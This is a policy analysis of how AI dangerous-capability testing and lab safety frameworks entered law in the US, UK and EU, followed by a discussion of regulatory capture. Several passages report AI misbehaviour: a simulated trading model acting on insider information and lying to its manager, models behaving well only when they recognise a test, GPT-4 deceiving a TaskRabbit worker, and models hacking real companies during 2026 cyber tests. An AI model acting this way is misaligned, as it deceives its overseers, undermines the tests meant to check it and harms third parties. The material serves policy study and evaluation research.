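| Situational awareness: recognizing that it is a model, and whether someone is testing it | No | No | Appendix | No |
| Political strategy: planning how to gain and use political influence | No | No | No | No |

Three of the four entries for Biden's order come from its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The fourth, self-replication, comes from a separate reporting clause. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, "self-replication or propagation", and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". That last item could cover persuasion, but it more likely means models that operate other programs. The clause covered testing "that the company has conducted" (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register,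 2023), so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

*Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, names none of the nine capabilities, so it has no column in the table. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies and labs agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for "potentially harmful capabilities". China had signed the summit's main declaration but did not join this agreement. Developers would devise and run safety tests, and governments recognized that they had a growing role in making sure someone outside the company also tested the models.

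Britain set up its AI Safety Institute to test models for dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the closest of these texts to the paper. It promised tests of "weapons acquisition", the paper's own label, and of whether models can deceive their operators or "autonomously replicate". It added that the Institute might track whether AI can help build more powerful AI.

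The British case is fairly strong by the four tests for borrowing. The paper came first, some of the wording matches, and there was a direct link through Leung, a co-author who joined the government's team in October 2023 and later became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute. The EU has personal links too, since two other co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

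Tests for weapons and hacking are poor evidence by themselves of where the official tests came from, because security agencies worried about both long before chatbots existed. Tests for self-replication are better evidence, because a ministry would be unlikely to think of it on its own. The Alignment Research Center had been testing lab models for it since before the paper came out. The idea clearly came from the small circle of people who tested frontier models, but it can't be credited to any single document.

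Governments also weakened the plan. The paper, written mostly by lab employees, had called for mandatory audits, but the Institute, the first government body created to do the testing, depended on companies' cooperation. It would not declare any system safe and took no responsibility for release decisions. In the paper's terms, its role fell between that of an outside researcher and an auditor.

### What happened to alignment tests

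The British statement first promised to examine "abilities and tendencies" that could lead to a loss of control, but its box on the Institute's priorities mentioned only abilities. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) defined evaluations as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system", without mentioning tendencies.

The statement from the Bletchley summit mentions only capabilities, which is odd because the Institute had shown an alignment test there. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had built a simulated company with an AI model as its stock trader. The model had information that insider trading was illegal. It then received a tip about a merger while a colleague warned that the firm might go bankrupt. It traded on the tip 70% of the time, and when its manager asked about inside information, it frequently lied. The Institute called this a demonstration and drew no conclusions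 about how often this would happen in real use.

The EU kept more than capabilities in its code. CSET notes that providers must also consider a model's "propensities", such as its tendency to make things up. The law firm BCLP lists misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness" as other examples from the code. However, providers must define the risk tiers that their safeguards depend on by capabilities, and "may additionally incorporate" propensities, according to the text METR quotes. California's S.B. 53 calls for thresholds based on capabilities alone.

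The official texts have the same gap on alignment as the safety policies that labs wrote for themselves, so governments didn't introduce it. METR's comparison lists misalignment or loss of control as a covered risk for only three of the twelve companies with safety frameworks: Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. Google DeepMind expresses even its misalignment thresholds as "critical capability levels".

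There are decent reasons for putting capability tests first. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because a tester has to show that a model will behave well across a huge range of situations, including ones nobody has thought of. If a model says it doesn't mind being shut down, the tester still doesn't know what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. By contrast, a single success is enough to show that a model has a capability.

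The Institute said it concentrated on risks that were significant and plausible and for which it had expertise or partners. The government argued that only states could run tests requiring secret national security knowledge. This is a strong argument for having officials test models for weapons-related capabilities, but it doesn't apply to alignment, where a government has no secret knowledge to contribute.

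Capability tests are also easier to write into law. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) illustrate a specific rule with a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities following a set protocol. They warn that specific rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking, and recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision.

The paper deliberately left out two other kinds of risk. Structural risks depend heavily on the society around a model, so testing the model reveals less about them. Harm from incompetence, such as bad medical advice, seemed to be a job for existing tests of accuracy. In Britain, the Institute's 2023 plan still included bias, privacy and effects on democracy. In one of its early tests, a model gave career advice to a teenager interested in French and history. It recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the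 time if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent. The EU code also covers some harm from incompetence, since it lists unreliable performance among the propensities.

### American testing in 2026

In the United States, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Britain suggested this practice in 2023.

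The announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities" without listing them. A month later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme built around classified cyber tests. It is the narrowest text in the table. Companies may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

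The presidential text no longer mentions weapons, deception or self-replication, though CAISI may still test for them. This is a bigger change than the shift the Congressional Research Service sees from AI safety, which it illustrates with aligning systems to human values, to AI security. The Service's description slightly overstates the contrast with Biden's order, because the tests named in that order were also mostly about capabilities.

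The cyber tests are secret, so outsiders can't check them. The White House finalized them in August. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with it in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

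Some secrecy is sensible because it makes a test harder to game. Shevlane and colleagues suggested secrecy for certain tests, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and the British institute also keeps its methods confidential. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still publish what it tests for, what counts as passing, and what happens to a model that fails. The consequences can be severe even under a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

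### What a test can establish

If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into similar networks, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers, with these methods, didn't get it to succeed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step, so a tester who had finished before then would have underestimated it.

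Clean results on alignment tests are even harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, and a developer runs *n* tests without seeing a problem. The chance of that happening is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

After 1,000 clean tests, the misbehavior rate *p* could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time. If customers gave it ten million tasks a day, it would misbehave on 30,000 of them. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

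The second assumption has become harder to defend. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model able to recognize a test could behave well just to pass it. Anthropic still counted test recognition among the weak points of its own safety case in August 2026. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its clean results, however many, are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Situational awareness is therefore an important capability to include, but of the official texts above, only the EU code lists it.

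Even an accurate score doesn't measure harm, so a large rise in scores need not mean an equal rise in danger. In its early work, the British institute found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. But it also found that chatbots and web search often gave people broadly the same level of information. In some cases a chatbot's coaching did help more, but chatbots were also wrong often enough that they could leave a novice worse off.

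The criteria in company frameworks from 2025 are closer to measuring harm, which makes them more relevant and harder to apply. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much additional harm to expect "at severe scale". Answering either question requires estimating who would try an attack, what they could have done without the model, and whether they could get the materials and do the lab work. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices, which Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, come closer to an answer than a quiz does, but they can't measure how many people want to build a weapon.

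The gap between tests and real attacks is smaller for hacking, because a model that attacks a practice network uses the same skills, and often the same software, as one that attacks a real company. In 2026, several models attacked both practice networks and real companies.

### When the test does the damage

After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed in late July 2026 that some of its own models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days later, the White House finished designing its own hacking tests but did not immediately explain what it would measure or how it would report the results.

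Anthropic's assessment of its incidents, published in September after it had disclosed a fourth, describes models mistaking a real environment for a test, the reverse of the usual worry that models will recognize when they are being tested. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. The capability tests produced some of the year's best evidence about alignment, but they also harmed companies that hadn't agreed to take part.

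Official vocabulary has no good word for a test whose effects escape the test environment. In these texts, testing is something a developer does to protect people, and harm comes later, from release or misuse. California's duty to report a model that deceives its developer, for example, doesn't even apply to tests designed to bring out deception. That exemption is reasonable if the test is isolated, since otherwise companies would have to report every successful experiment, but the drafters evidently weren't thinking of tests that affect the outside world.

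Shevlane and colleagues listed harm during testing as one of four hazards of dangerous capability evaluations. They warned that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. They gave a mild example of harm during testing, in which the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 by using it to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. They recommended safety protocols for testers and tight control of a risky model's access to networks. The definition of red-teaming in Biden's order noted that it often takes place "in a controlled environment" but did not require one. CAISI's announcement mentions classified facilities and models without safeguards, but no rules for containing those models.

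In Europe, the gap has become a legal dispute. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this means the law doesn't cover the labs' tests. But the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and it wouldn't protect further tests of a model that was already on sale. The labs can answer that they thought the models were in a simulation, so they never chose real-world conditions. If that argument succeeds, a company whose containment fails by accident will have fewer duties than one that deliberately tests in real-world conditions.

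By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. To make progress, it will probably have to decide whether a safety law can regulate safety tests themselves.

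## How company safety frameworks became legal duties

Labs wrote safety frameworks to decide in advance how they would respond to the results of dangerous capability tests. In September 2023, only one lab had published a framework, and no law required one. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's Code of Practice also calls for a framework.

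The laws mostly leave open how good the framework has to be.

### One idea, four names

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center's testing team, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organization METR. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and the idea has since appeared in official texts under three other names.

| Text | Name | Wording |
|---|---|---|
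| Anthropic, September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | A threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections" (from version 2.2, the policy in 2025) |
| UK government, October 2023 | "Responsible capability scaling" | Companies should set risk thresholds in advance and tie safeguards to them |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Safety and Security Framework | "appropriate systemic risk tiers", which are "defined in terms of model capabilities" |
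| California's S.B. 53, September 2025 | Frontier AI framework | "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" |

The evidence of borrowing is good on three of the four questions for tracing influence. Anthropic's text came first. The official texts share its structure, in which the company chooses levels of ability and plans safeguards for each. That structure is fairly particular, since a government starting from nothing might have set a maximum failure rate or licensed each product instead. California's legislators also acknowledged the source. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full law, in which the legislature finds that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". For Britain and the EU, the evidence is contact between officials and labs. Anthropic wrote to the British government, and the EU's drafters held workshops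 with companies.

The fourth question, whether another source is equally likely, makes it harder to credit a lab. METR, a nonprofit, had the idea before Anthropic had a policy. The California Legislature's analysis of S.B. 53 lists three sponsors, all advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The labs' main contribution was to show that a company could write a framework and keep operating.

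The most closely copied passage in S.B. 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. One of the report's principles is that policymakers can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices", and the legislature adopted the entire sentence as a finding.

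Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as three key instruments for increasing transparency. Another finding in S.B. 53 repeats their sentence but omits third-party evaluations. This edit removed much of the verification from an approach the experts had called "trust but verify". Legislators had already removed the duty to hire an outside evaluator from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

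### What companies have to do

California puts its main duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it sets thresholds and checks whether a model has reached them
- what safeguards it applies as a result
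- how it uses third parties to assess risks
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally

The company must review the framework at least once a year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, unless it specifies another "reasonable schedule". It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

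Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company in this category.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the result brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". The law applies from January 2027, with penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

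Illinois added an independent audit of companies' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction requires, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that the audits start in 2028. Auditors must identify where a developer has failed to comply, and can face penalties themselves.

In the EU, companies can sign the voluntary Code to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and publish summaries if needed. The Act's duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fining a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

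| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Company discloses how far it used any |
| New York | 72 hours | Company discloses whether it used any |
| Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours as in California | Mandatory audits from 2028 |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Required, with exceptions |

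These deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. In California, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count without such harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. So a model that breaks into another company's systems but injures nobody may never trigger a report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The EU's five-day category seems much better suited to such a case.

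### A duty to keep your own promises

The state laws require a company to have a framework and follow it, but they don't set a level of safety for its models to reach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection to the California law. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) likewise concludes that nothing in the state's law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

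Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's catastrophic risk standard as a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate. This seems to overstate the standard. The legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the law's introductory findings. The penalties section covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and developers' failures to follow their own frameworks, but not carelessness.

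The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a real safety standard. It "would bar model releases that pose certain risks" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but later amendments removed that provision. CSIS illustrates the consequence with Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, noting that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have released the same model.

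Whether anyone can reject a framework depends on what is wrong with it. California's Attorney General could argue that a company that left out one of the state's ten subjects had failed to publish "a compliant document", but he would have a much weaker case against a company that covered all ten and set its thresholds absurdly high. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no stated power to approve or refuse a framework. New York's new office should at least give someone in government the job of reading frameworks, and an Illinois auditor can report that a company broke its own rules. But none of them has a required level of safety to compare those rules with.

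This concern is practical because existing frameworks vary so much. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management. The best company scored 34%, and all were rated weak or very weak. A framework of that quality could satisfy all three state laws.

The European Commission has more grounds to challenge a company's judgment. The Code requires "appropriate" risk tiers, and the AI Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risk. So although the company first decides what risk is acceptable, the Commission can find that the company has followed its framework faithfully and still hasn't done enough.

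### A lab loosens a threshold

Suppose a lab promises in its framework to apply strong safeguards once a model helps novices complete 20% more steps of a biological weapons exercise than novices with a search engine. Its new model raises that figure to 30%, but the safeguards aren't ready. The lab raises the threshold to 40% and releases the model on schedule.

California's Attorney General can sue a lab that releases a model in violation of its own safety framework, even if the lab changes the framework the next day. The lab would have complied if it had changed the framework to permit the release beforehand.

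The lab then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until nearly a month after the release. But the model report must come out by release day and summarize the test results, so a careful reader might notice that a 30% score exceeds the 20% threshold on the company's website and ask why.

The justification must be truthful, but it doesn't have to be a strong one. A lab that invented a study showing that 20% was harmless would risk a penalty for a false statement, while a lab that wrote "our competitors have released similar models" would probably avoid one. In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it published the new policy and explained its reasons, which is roughly what California requires of a company that loosens its legally required safety framework.

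| Regime | What officials can do about the new threshold |
|---|---|
| California | Check that the lab published the change and its reasons. Sue if it released the model first, missed the deadline or lied. |
| New York | Much the same, with an oversight office that may notice sooner. |
| Illinois | Much the same. From 2028 an auditor also checks the lab's conduct, but against the looser threshold if that was in force at the time. |
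| EU | Ask for the lab's reasoning and test the model. The Commission can then demand more safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose a fine. |

Even in Europe, the lab could defend a 40% threshold. According to the text METR quotes, a company's tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A 40% threshold meets both requirements, so the dispute would be about whether it was appropriate. The lab could also abandon the Code, but it would then have to persuade the Commission that it complied with the Act in some other way.

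The state laws also give a company's lawyers a reason to advise it to promise less in future. Two labs could release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards. If one had promised to act at 20% and didn't, while the other had never promised to act below 40%, only the first would have broken the law.

### Edelman and the employers

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied an earlier case of companies shaping the meaning of a law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence that an employer was treating people fairly, often without asking whether the measures worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by pointing to their complaint procedures.

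Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law's content ends up coming from the organizations it regulates. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined a sample of federal court rulings and found that this deference grew over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the person suing had little power and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives. A lab's ability to contain its next model is about as hard to observe.

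Part of the danger is that a company can adopt a procedure without changing what it does, which sociologists call decoupling. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies and found significant decoupling. The staff built review processes and tools but had little authority over products. They had more success when they could present a change as a response to regulation, but this helped only with issues that fit a compliance or quality argument. The sample is small, and ethics staff may have less influence than the people who run a frontier lab's safety tests. Still, the findings suggest that a legal duty gives more influence to people inside a company who want it to be more careful, at least on the subjects the law covers.

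S.B. 53 doesn't fit Edelman's theory neatly. In her account, the law comes first, companies fill in its meaning, and judges accept the result years later. California's legislature instead voted to make following the companies' own practice a legal duty, so a court doesn't need to defer to a company's framework in order to enforce it. Brookings describes much of the law as codifying what major companies already claimed to do.

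The theory fits better where an official text is vague. One example is the EU's "appropriate" tiers. The AI Office will have to decide what the word means, and will mostly have companies' frameworks to compare. American courts could face a similar problem when someone sues a lab for negligence. California has already legislated on part of this. Under S.B. 813, Moses explains, an independent audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability. Judges may therefore consider the audit without treating it as decisive, a caution Edelman found missing in discrimination law.

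### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a good place to look for endogeneity because the company wrote it for named laws. It serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework in California, and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in Europe. Its main parts have quite different origins:

| Part of the framework | Apparent source |
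|---|---|
| The basic design | METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, which OpenAI credits |
| Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, almost word for word |
| Severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | California law |
| Loss of control, including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | California law |
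| Harmful manipulation as a category of risk | EU Code |

The last row is the best evidence that labs do not simply write their own law. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. The EU Code, published three months later, requires every signatory to assess manipulation risk, and OpenAI's framework now covers it again.

Manipulation came back without a threshold, though. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but only a paragraph on manipulation, which calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It could well be right, since an influence campaign involves many accounts and a real audience, which are hard to reproduce in a test. But under the Code, companies are supposed to set measurable tiers for each risk they identify. The full framework may contain more than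 the public summary. If it doesn't, and the AI Office accepts monitoring as a substitute, a company's view of what is practical will have determined what the rule means, much as Edelman described in writing about endogeneity.

There is a similar gap on internal use. California requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases" and only for the risk of getting around oversight. The gap matters in practice because the Hugging Face breach involved unreleased models. The Attorney General could treat OpenAI's framework as incomplete. If he doesn't, other companies will have reason to copy its narrower coverage.

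OpenAI has also separated its legal duties from its other promises by keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. For models at its highest threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them. The compliance framework has the same threshold for biological weapons, but its clearest prohibition is that a model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed". California penalizes a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, which for OpenAI now means the compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is harder to enforce, unless OpenAI misleads the public about it. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework and decides which ones are necessary.

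The documents have also given OpenAI's critics specific promises to check, and breaking those promises could cost the company money under California's AI safety law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In Edelman's cases, by contrast, a company's written procedures mostly protected it in court.

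A bigger test comes from a lawsuit under older law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

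Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine about harm to the community, and liability under it doesn't depend on what a company promised. A court hearing that claim may have to decide for itself what safeguards would have been adequate. OpenAI will presumably cite its frameworks. If the judge accepts them as proof of reasonable care, the ruling will be a clear example of Edelman's theory in AI. OpenAI will have a much harder time if the judge asks whether the frameworks worked, because its agents got out.

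### The case for starting with disclosure

Defenders of these laws say nobody yet knows enough to write a better standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation and recommended policies that generate evidence for later ones. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, they found benefits in using industry's expertise while checking its claims independently.

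This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, since a law built around the biology quizzes of 2023 would have been out of date within a year or two. It is a weaker argument against letting an agency reject a plainly inadequate framework, because the agency could revise its judgments as the science improved.

Disclosure has also made it riskier for companies to break promises. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of compute to alignment research, and no law penalized it for failing to deliver. If a company now puts a promise like that in its Californian framework, the state's Attorney General can enforce it until the company removes it.

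*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's November 2026 account of the law's first year, argues that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait (Ziosi, 2026). S.B. 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their safeguards and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The paper recommends that California build up its capacity for independent assessment, get better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that improves itself.

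The account is well informed but hardly detached. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, had also been a lead writer of the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report and contributed to this account, has since moved to Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had earlier disputed the "verify" part. It argued that S.B. 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this. The state can review what companies send it, but the law does not set up regular inspections. Bonta's subpoena shows that officials can still demand evidence once they suspect something. They did not learn of the Hugging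 Face breach through the law's reporting duty.

If the defense is right, the rules should get stricter as evidence comes in, and there are some signs of this. Illinois included the audits that California had dropped. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options by 16 November for four measures that would go beyond S.B. 53: mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

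But the first version of a law can also be hard to change. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", as New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills towards it. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois law, and in June 2026 it proposed writing the three states' approach into federal law and preempting the states. If Congress agreed, states would find it much harder to change a starting point that defenders had justified as easy to improve. The California experts had warned that early design choices can create "enduring path dependencies".

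Legislation is slow even without Congress. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a stricter law passed in 2027 would apply from 2028, the year Illinois begins its audits.

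## Whether labs have captured the definition of adequate safety

California requires large developers to follow safety rules that they write themselves, and critics call this regulatory capture. To prove capture, critics have to show that companies influenced the requirement and that it works against the public interest. People who accuse AI companies of capture usually offer evidence of influence but assume the harm.

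### Where the idea comes from

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His best examples were rules that kept competitors out. Established companies prefer such rules to subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money. By then, America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains.

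Scholars have identified Stigler's article with regulatory capture ever since it was published, but he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Even a useful safety rule can protect large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. Similarly, a safety law that cost every AI developer $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million and 0.01% from one with $50 billion.

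Later scholars wanted more proof of capture than Stigler's followers had offered. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that observers diagnose capture whenever a regulator fails. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Historians have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected to happen. Similarly, a chief executive's request to Congress for regulation isn't evidence of what the company got.

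Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is strict. Regulation is captured only if it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and if the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted this work to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and is caused by industry influence on policymakers. A good rule that companies lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials came up with themselves. Most commentators on AI use the word for Stigler's case, in which large companies ask for strict rules to keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues also use it for cases where companies lobby for weak rules.

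The most visible form of influence is lobbying. The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. A company can also control what officials know by choosing which results to publish or which measurements everyone argues about. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared it to debating strategy with a military that produces all the statistics.

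The least visible form of capture is a shared outlook, which Wei and colleagues call cultural capture. Officials tend to agree with people they know, resemble or admire, even when nobody has asked them for anything. One interviewee thought some politicians simply wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". A register of meetings would help to expose lobbying, but it wouldn't show which officials admire the people they meet.

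### What researchers have counted

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews and contacted nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Their full list has 15 mechanisms. The counts for nine of them are:

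| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, or supply the default standards and measurements | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet and lobby policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise or prestige | 7 |
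| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or favors to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or tie up regulators | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can digest | 1 |

Agenda-setting is the mechanism closest to the charge that frontier labs have captured the definition of adequate safety. One think tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The low count for information overload is consistent with what Tran and colleagues later found in public comments.

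The counts show which mechanisms the experts noticed, but not how well any of them worked. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of possible mechanisms probably made them more likely to name several. Most did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, which makes it difficult to show that a rule goes against it. They gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews.

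In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories and searched 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances and concluded that policymakers should treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what causes it. They took 25 of the articles from a collection they had built on capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen.

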